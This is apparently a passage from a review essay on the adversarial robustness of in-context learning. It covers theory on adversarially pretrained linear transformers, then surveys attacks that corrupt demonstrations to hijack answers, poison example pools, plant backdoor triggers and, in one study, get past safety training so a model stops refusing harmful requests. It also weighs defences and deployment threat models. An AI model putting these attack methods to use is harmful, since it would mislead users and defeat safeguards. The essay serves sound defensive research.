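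$$\mu,\ \Sigma\mu,\ \Sigma^2\mu,\ \ldots,\ \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$$

The Krylov subspace contains every vector that such combinations can produce, however long the list. Its dimension r is the number of vectors in the list before another multiplication by Σ gives a combination of the earlier ones. When the features are uncorrelated, r is the number of different variances among the features with a nonzero mean.

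In the example, the variances are 1 and 9, so r = 2. The vectors μ = (1, 3) and Σμ = (1, 27) point in different directions, and the robust direction is

$$(0.5,\ 0.3)=0.55\,\mu-0.05\,\Sigma\mu$$

Two layers can produce this combination. If both variances were equal, Σμ would be a multiple of μ, and one layer would be enough.

Kumano explicitly constructs a network that produces the required vector, since the fact that some combination of layers can reach each vector in the subspace does not guarantee that one network can produce the required one. Each layer except the last sets the relative weight of one component of the mean, then removes that component from the features so that later layers do not change that weight. The last layer sets the remaining weight and adjusts the overall scale.

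With N demonstrations, the averages differ from their true values by about 1/√N. The excess error (the amount above the robust Bayes error) is only of order 1/N, because the error rate is flat near its minimum and a small mistake in the direction raises the error rate by roughly the square of that mistake.

### Standard pretraining aims for the wrong direction

Suitable weights are useful only if training finds them. For a transformer with at least r layers, adversarially pretrained on T tasks, Kumano proves that the excess error on any new task is, with high probability, at most of order

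$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N$$

Halving the first term requires four times as many training tasks, and halving the second requires twice as many demonstrations. The bound's constants are unspecified and can depend on the dimension and the number of layers, so the bound does not determine how many tasks a particular model needs.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Kumano's proof that gradient flow reaches this loss covers only two-layer models with r at most 2. It makes the loss convex by fixing every matrix except the one that compares tokens in the last layer, and it assumes that the weights stay within a fixed bound during training.

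Standard pretraining with unlimited tasks and demonstrations leads to the direction Σ⁻¹μ. If r is at least 2 and the attack radius is above zero, this differs from the robust direction, so the error under attack stays above the robust Bayes error by a fixed amount. In the example with a radius of 0.58, the gap is 1.2 percentage points. More data cannot close it, because the model is already optimal for unperturbed queries. If r = 1, the two directions coincide and standard pretraining is also optimal under attack.

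For the same reason, adversarial pretraining reduces clean accuracy whenever r is at least 2, even with unlimited data. In the example, the clean error rises from 7.9% to 8.7%.

Kumano takes the fixed gap as a sign that linear transformers need adversarial training to become robust. That seems too strong. The theorem proves that training on clean queries is not enough, but random noise could achieve the same result as adversarial training. If a developer adds Gaussian noise with variance τ to every feature of the training queries and leaves the demonstrations clean, the queries have covariance Σ + τI. Standard training then leads to (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, which is exactly the robust direction. In the example, the noise would need a variance of 1. The developer would have to choose τ correctly, whereas adversarial training finds the right balance automatically.

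### Why robust prediction needs more demonstrations

The fixed gap applies to unlimited demonstrations. For limited prompts, Kumano shows that coming close to the best possible error takes on the order of √d demonstrations when the query is attacked, but only one when it is clean. This result holds if the length of μ grows like √d and the attack cancels all but a fixed amount of that length.

Suppose d = 10,000, every feature has variance 1, μ has length 100 and the attack radius is 98. An estimate of μ from a single demonstration is off by about 45 degrees. This hardly matters on clean queries, because the clusters are so far apart that even a poor direction separates them. Under attack, even the best direction has a margin of only 100 − 98 = 2, and an error in the estimated direction can easily eliminate that margin.

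Averaging N demonstrations reduces the squared angle to about 1/N, so the margin shrinks by about 100/(2N). With 25 demonstrations, it shrinks by almost 2 and the error under attack is about 48%. The error falls to 7% with 100 demonstrations and 3% with 400, compared with a robust Bayes error of 2.3%. About √10,000 = 100 demonstrations are therefore needed.

All the variances in this example are equal, so standard and adversarial pretraining have the same target direction and need the same number of demonstrations. Adversarial pretraining therefore does not cause the difference. The theorem also compares a nearly trivial clean problem with a hard one under attack, and the difference could be much smaller when the clean problem is harder.

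### Experiments on clusters and images

Kumano tested the theory with d = 100, r = 10 and an attack radius of 0.8, about 40% of the length of μ. With 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 demonstrations per prompt, an adversarially pretrained 10-layer model essentially reached the robust Bayes error. A 10-layer model with standard pretraining remained far from it.

An adversarially pretrained model with only two layers was also close to optimal. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that r layers are enough but does not rule out fewer. Layers can also transform the features, which lets two layers produce terms up to Σ³μ, although they cannot choose all the coefficients freely. Therefore, r does not reliably indicate how many layers a model needs in practice.

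The next table gives accuracies for 10-layer models trained on 1,000 tasks.

| Demonstrations | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

More demonstrations made the standard models more accurate on clean queries but generally less accurate under attack. A likely reason is that a longer prompt lets the model estimate its fragile direction more precisely. The standard models' accuracy under attack varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 21 points.

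Kumano considers these results consistent with the greater need for demonstrations under attack, but they are weak evidence for it. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 1,000 raised the adversarially pretrained models' accuracy under attack by 2.1 points, less than the 3.3-point gain in the standard models' clean accuracy.

The image experiments used six-layer transformers with softmax attention. Each prompt had 50 labelled images from each of two classes, and the test classes did not appear in training. The models received each image compressed to 512 numbers, and the adversary could perturb those numbers directly.

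| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

These results suggest that robustness can carry over to new classes in models with softmax. The adversarial models started from the weights of the standard ones, so the experiment tested adversarial fine-tuning rather than adversarial pretraining from random weights. The exact attack can't be used with softmax, so Kumano trained the models against a 10-step gradient search and tested them with two stronger 100-step searches, which could still miss successful attacks.

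### One mean and one covariance for every task

The main limitation of the theory is that all its tasks share μ and Σ. The model can therefore store the right balance between consistency and robustness in its weights during pretraining, and it only has to infer from the prompt how the clusters are rotated.

The stored balance can fail badly if the covariance changes. Suppose a two-layer model has learned the combination 0.55μ − 0.05Σμ from the example. If a new task has a second variance of 16 instead of 9, the same combination gives the direction (0.5, −0.75). The second feature now counts against the correct class, and the model misclassifies about 72% of clean queries. Other weights can produce the same direction on the training tasks, and some might do better on the new task, but the theorem does not guarantee that training selects them.

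Kumano leaves tasks with different means or covariances to future work. The image experiments go somewhat beyond the theory, since different pairs of classes have different means and covariances. However, they do not show how much these can differ from those of the training tasks before robustness fails.

The proofs also need independent checking. Kumano discloses that generative AI tools helped formulate the mathematical claims and supplied critical ingredients for the proofs, but reports having checked every proof. The formula for the robust direction is easy to verify by hand and agrees with earlier work. The bounds for finite numbers of tasks and demonstrations rest on longer arguments, which need the closest review.

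## Corrupted demonstrations in language models

When a language model classifies text, each demonstration is a passage with a label, such as a film review marked "positive". An adversary can control a linear layer by giving one demonstration an arbitrarily large value, but cannot do this with text. Three studies still changed language models' answers by editing a few words, characters or tokens in the passages. These are feature attacks because they leave the labels unchanged. An earlier study, *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), also attacked only the demonstrations, editing words and characters while limiting how far each passage could differ from the original.

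The models in these studies date from 2019 to 2024. Their accuracies are evidence of how in-context learning can fail, but newer models may behave differently.

### Forcing the same answer to every query

Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, try to make a model call every film review positive. Their attacker publishes the model with built-in demonstrations and can therefore use the model's weights to search for harmful edits. The attack adds a few tokens to the text of every demonstration.

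With eight demonstrations, the gradient-guided attack lowered accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews from between 81% and 93% to below 1% in all four models, while accuracy on positive reviews was 100%. In the same setting, a gradient-free attack modelled on the earlier study lowered accuracy on negative reviews by less than 4 points. The gradient-guided attack was less reliable with only two demonstrations. Accuracy on negative reviews was then 0% for OPT-6.7B but 73% for Llama-3.1-8B.

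Zhou and colleagues' main defence adds a few clean demonstrations before or after the attacked ones. They compare it with a filter that deletes words that look out of place. The table gives accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews with four attacked demonstrations.

| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean demonstrations before | Clean demonstrations after | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% | 17.6% |
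| Vicuna-7B | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% | 8.0% |

### Poisoning the pool of examples

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, study an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy. The attacker can edit the dataset from which a user randomly draws demonstrations, but does not know the user's model, queries or prompt format. The attacker makes at most five edits to each passage, choosing them to change the internal activations of an open model as much as possible. The edits replace words with synonyms, replace characters or add tokens.

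He and colleagues tested eight models on five classification datasets, usually with five demonstrations. The next table shows their SST-2 results when the attacker has edited the whole pool. For comparison, one column shows results with random labels and unchanged text.

| Model attacked | Model used to choose the edits | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
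| Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | GPT-J-6B | 85.4% | 82.8% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | Llama2-7B | 85.4% | 82.8% | 31.7% | 31.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama2-7B | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | Llama2-7B | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 86.1% | 82.3% |

The lowest figures are puzzling because SST-2 has only two labels, so random guessing would be right about half the time. At 18.5% accuracy, Llama2-7B must either reverse most labels or give answers that are neither "positive" nor "negative". Invalid answers seem more likely, since the attack is designed only to disturb the activations and nothing in that goal particularly favors reversed labels. If so, a user could recover much of the lost accuracy by restricting the model to the two valid labels.

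### Spreading a limited number of edits over a sequence

*BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies demonstrations that arrive one at a time, so the attacker must edit each one before seeing the later ones or the query. The attacker first uses similar data to learn how to divide a fixed perturbation budget among the positions, then changes up to three tokens per demonstration. Under the stated threat model, the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, but both stages use gradients, so in practice it needs the weights or a good substitute.

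On SST-2 with 12 demonstrations, this attack succeeded 42% of the time against OPT-30B, compared with 32% when the attacker divided the budget evenly. An attacker who could edit all the demonstrations together succeeded 62% of the time. Chu and colleagues also attacked a small transformer trained on linear functions, and the learned division of the budget again raised the model's error faster than an even division. A single linear layer ignores the order of its demonstrations, so an attacker would on average gain nothing by favouring particular positions. The advantage of the learned division suggests that some positions are more worth attacking in more complex transformers.

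These figures need checking, however. Across four models and three datasets, all 12 reported clean accuracies are exactly 2.00 points higher with 12 demonstrations than with three, which would almost never happen with separate measurements. Another experiment in the paper reports a 93% success rate against an OPT model on SST-2 with four demonstrations, about twice the rates in the main results for a similar setting.

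### Is one corrupted demonstration enough?

Zhou et al. and Chu et al. edit every demonstration, so neither study directly tests whether altering just one is enough to control the model. But Llama-3.1-8B was still 73% accurate on negative reviews when both demonstrations in a two-example prompt were altered, so the same attack is unlikely to control the model by altering only one.

He and colleagues' experiments with partly poisoned data are more informative. When the attacker could edit 10% of the pool, Llama2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 fell by more than 7 points, and at 20% it fell by 15. A fully poisoned pool lowers accuracy by about 70 points. With five random draws from the pool, three simple assumptions predict very different losses:

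| Assumption | Loss with 10% of the pool poisoned | Loss with 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| One poisoned demonstration does all the damage | 29 points | 47 points |
| Damage is proportional to the number of poisoned demonstrations | 7 points | 14 points |
| Only a majority of poisoned demonstrations does damage | 0.6 points | 4 points |
| Reported result | More than 7 points | 15 points |

The proportional rule fits best, and a linear layer with bounded values would also follow it. The results are averages over many prompts, so a single poisoned demonstration might still determine the answer to some queries. A poisoned demonstration also does more harm when the model depends heavily on its prompt, as in Jiao and colleagues' tasks with invented words and symbols.

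### Clean demonstrations help, but their position matters

In a linear layer, clean demonstrations dilute an attack equally well wherever they appear, but in language models their position can matter. Zhou and colleagues found that adding clean demonstrations before the attacked ones helped all four of their models on SST-2, while adding them afterwards did not help two of them. Chu and colleagues found that their attack lost less of its success than Zhou and colleagues' attack when clean demonstrations came first. They expect that shuffling the demonstrations could weaken their attack, because it relies on knowing where each demonstration appears.

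In both tests, the clean demonstrations went into prompts that were already under attack. If attackers expected this defence, they could search for edits that still work with clean demonstrations present, so the tests may overstate the recovery.

Qiu and colleagues measured dilution over a wider range, using 32 demonstrations. They edited some of the reviews to reverse their meaning, mainly with negation, and updated the labels so that every demonstration was still correctly labelled. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on SST-2 was 96.4% with no edited demonstrations, 94.7% with 16, 88.2% with 24, 72.9% with 28 and 56.9% with all 32. If the damage were proportional to the number of edited demonstrations, editing half of them would have lowered accuracy by about 20 points instead of 1.7. Unedited demonstrations probably give less protection against the attack by He and colleagues, because it optimises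 each edit to disturb the model and the prompt contains only five demonstrations.

The position of the edited demonstrations affected these models differently. When 24 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, Llama-2-7B did worst with the edited ones in the middle of the prompt (74.8%) or at the end (77.6%), whereas Llama-3.1-8B did worst with them at the start (83.4%, compared with 94.9% at random positions). A rule about where to put trusted examples that works for one model may therefore not work for another.

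In a backdoor attack, poisoned demonstrations teach a model to react to a hidden trigger. *ICLShield* (2025) proposes that the model learns the real task and the backdoor at the same time, and that both influence its answer. The paper's defence adjusts the balance between these two influences. Context hijacking involves a similar competition, between a stored fact and misleading statements, but in a backdoor attack both influences come from the prompt.

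### Transfer between models

Attacks transferred between language models better than one might expect from the results for small regression transformers, where Anwar and colleagues found little transfer between their largest models. He and colleagues chose synonym edits on Llama2-7B and tested them on five other open models. The edits reduced these models' average accuracy on SST-2 from 84% to 35%, compared with 18% when the edits were chosen on the same model they were used to attack. The transferred edits also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by roughly 10 points across the five datasets.

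The aims of the attacks can explain much of this difference. He and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, whereas Anwar and colleagues require a particular number. Evidence on targeted attacks against language models is thinner. Zhou and colleagues show that their added tokens still work with other demonstrations and on a second dataset of film reviews, but this is transfer between prompts, not models. Chu and colleagues report that examples built on an OPT model had a similar success rate on DeepSeek-V3, but they don't give the figure.

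### Larger models resist unoptimised edits better

Larger models were little better protected than smaller ones when attackers optimised the edits for the target model. In He and colleagues' experiments, synonym edits reduced accuracy on SST-2 to 19.4% for Pythia-6.9B and 17.5% for Pythia-2.8B. In Zhou and colleagues' test with eight demonstrations, LLaMA-13B was as easy to control as smaller models.

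Chu and colleagues found that their attack succeeded less often on larger models. On SST-2 with 12 demonstrations, its success rate fell from 53% for OPT-1.3B to 42% for OPT-30B. The error rate without the attack also fell, from 11% to 6%. If the success rate includes mistakes the model would have made anyway, this drop accounts for about half of the trend.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 held up far better than the open models, but the attacker had to choose the edits using Llama2-7B as a substitute. Either the GPT models' size or the use of a substitute could explain the difference, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

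Qiu and colleagues' May 2026 results include much newer models. Replacing all 32 demonstrations with edited ones hardly affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models on SST-2, but smaller models in the same families still lost accuracy. Adding distracting facts to every demonstration lowered accuracy on hard logic problems from 85.9% to 84.6% for Gemma-4-31B and from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

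This is encouraging, but the edits were the same for every model and nobody optimised them to cause errors. Some of the resistance may also be because the models barely need their demonstrations. Gemma-4-31B solved 87.3% of the hard logic problems with no demonstrations, slightly more than with clean ones. A gradient search against these models, on tasks they cannot solve without demonstrations, would test robustness much better.

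### What the regression theory leaves out

Prior knowledge is probably the most important omission from the theory. With random labels on a two-class task, about half the labels are wrong. In Frei and Vardi's linear transformer, the signal would vanish and accuracy would be about 50%. Llama2-7B still classified 82% of SST-2 reviews correctly, presumably because it had already learned what positive and negative reviews look like. On a dataset of tweets with four emotion labels, random labels lowered its accuracy from 73% to 44%, so the protection from prior knowledge depends on the task. Li and colleagues' theory of context hijacking includes a prior, but only as one fixed direction.

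Zhou and colleagues' attack controls the model's answer even though their prompts include an instruction that states the task. An instruction therefore does not guarantee that a model will ignore corrupted demonstrations, and the theory has no term for the conflict between the two.

With text, an attacker can combine ordinary words in ways that affect the model unusually strongly, and there is no direct equivalent of a range check. The closest is a perplexity filter, which flags improbable wording. He and colleagues found that synonym edits were the hardest of their three kinds of attack to detect with such a filter. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase the demonstrations before giving them to Llama2-7B. On SST-2, this raised accuracy from 20% to 80% against attacks that added tokens, but only from 19% to 52% against synonym edits, because a paraphrase can preserve a misleading choice of words.

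Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, a behaviour that regression models lack. Zhou and colleagues tested whether attacked demonstrations, which contain added adversarial tokens, could overcome this training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse 2.2% of harmful requests without demonstrations, 1.5% after four harmful demonstrations without the added tokens, and 62% when the tokens were added. Placing clean demonstrations between the attacked ones and the request reduced the rate to 9%, but placing them before the attacked ones did not help. The measure counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so it may exaggerate how much usable harmful content the model produced. Chu and colleagues report only 24% for the same attack on Llama 3.1 with four demonstrations.

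### How untrusted examples reach a prompt

The three studies suggest different ways an attacker could reach a deployed system. They tested their attacks on standard datasets, so their results are evidence of what an attacker could do, not of how often such attacks happen.

He and colleagues consider systems that retrieve examples from a database. An attacker might alter the reviews of one brand to make a model less accurate about it. Their experiments draw examples at random, so an attacker who has poisoned 10% of the data supplies one demonstration in ten on average. Real retrieval systems usually look for examples similar to the query. If an attacker can guess what users will ask and write matching examples, poisoned examples could make up a far larger share of the prompt than of the database.

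Retrieving demonstrations can also make a model rely too heavily on them. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2024) found that retrieval reduced the success of attacks on the query by 4.87% but increased the success of attacks on the demonstrations by 2%.

Shared prompts are riskier in another way, because whoever writes the prompt controls every demonstration. In the scenario Zhou and colleagues describe, a malicious publisher hides the attacked demonstrations on the system side, where users don't see them. A company could face the same problem if it copied a prompt from a library of ready-made ones without reading the examples. The prompt would then contain no clean demonstrations to dilute the attack unless the company added its own.

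When demonstrations come from customer messages, forms or other user-supplied records, each person usually controls only a few of them. However, someone who sends several records in a row may be able to choose their order, which matters to Chu and colleagues' attack. A system would give such an attacker less control over the share and position of corrupted examples if it selected demonstrations from many users, limited how many came from each and shuffled them.
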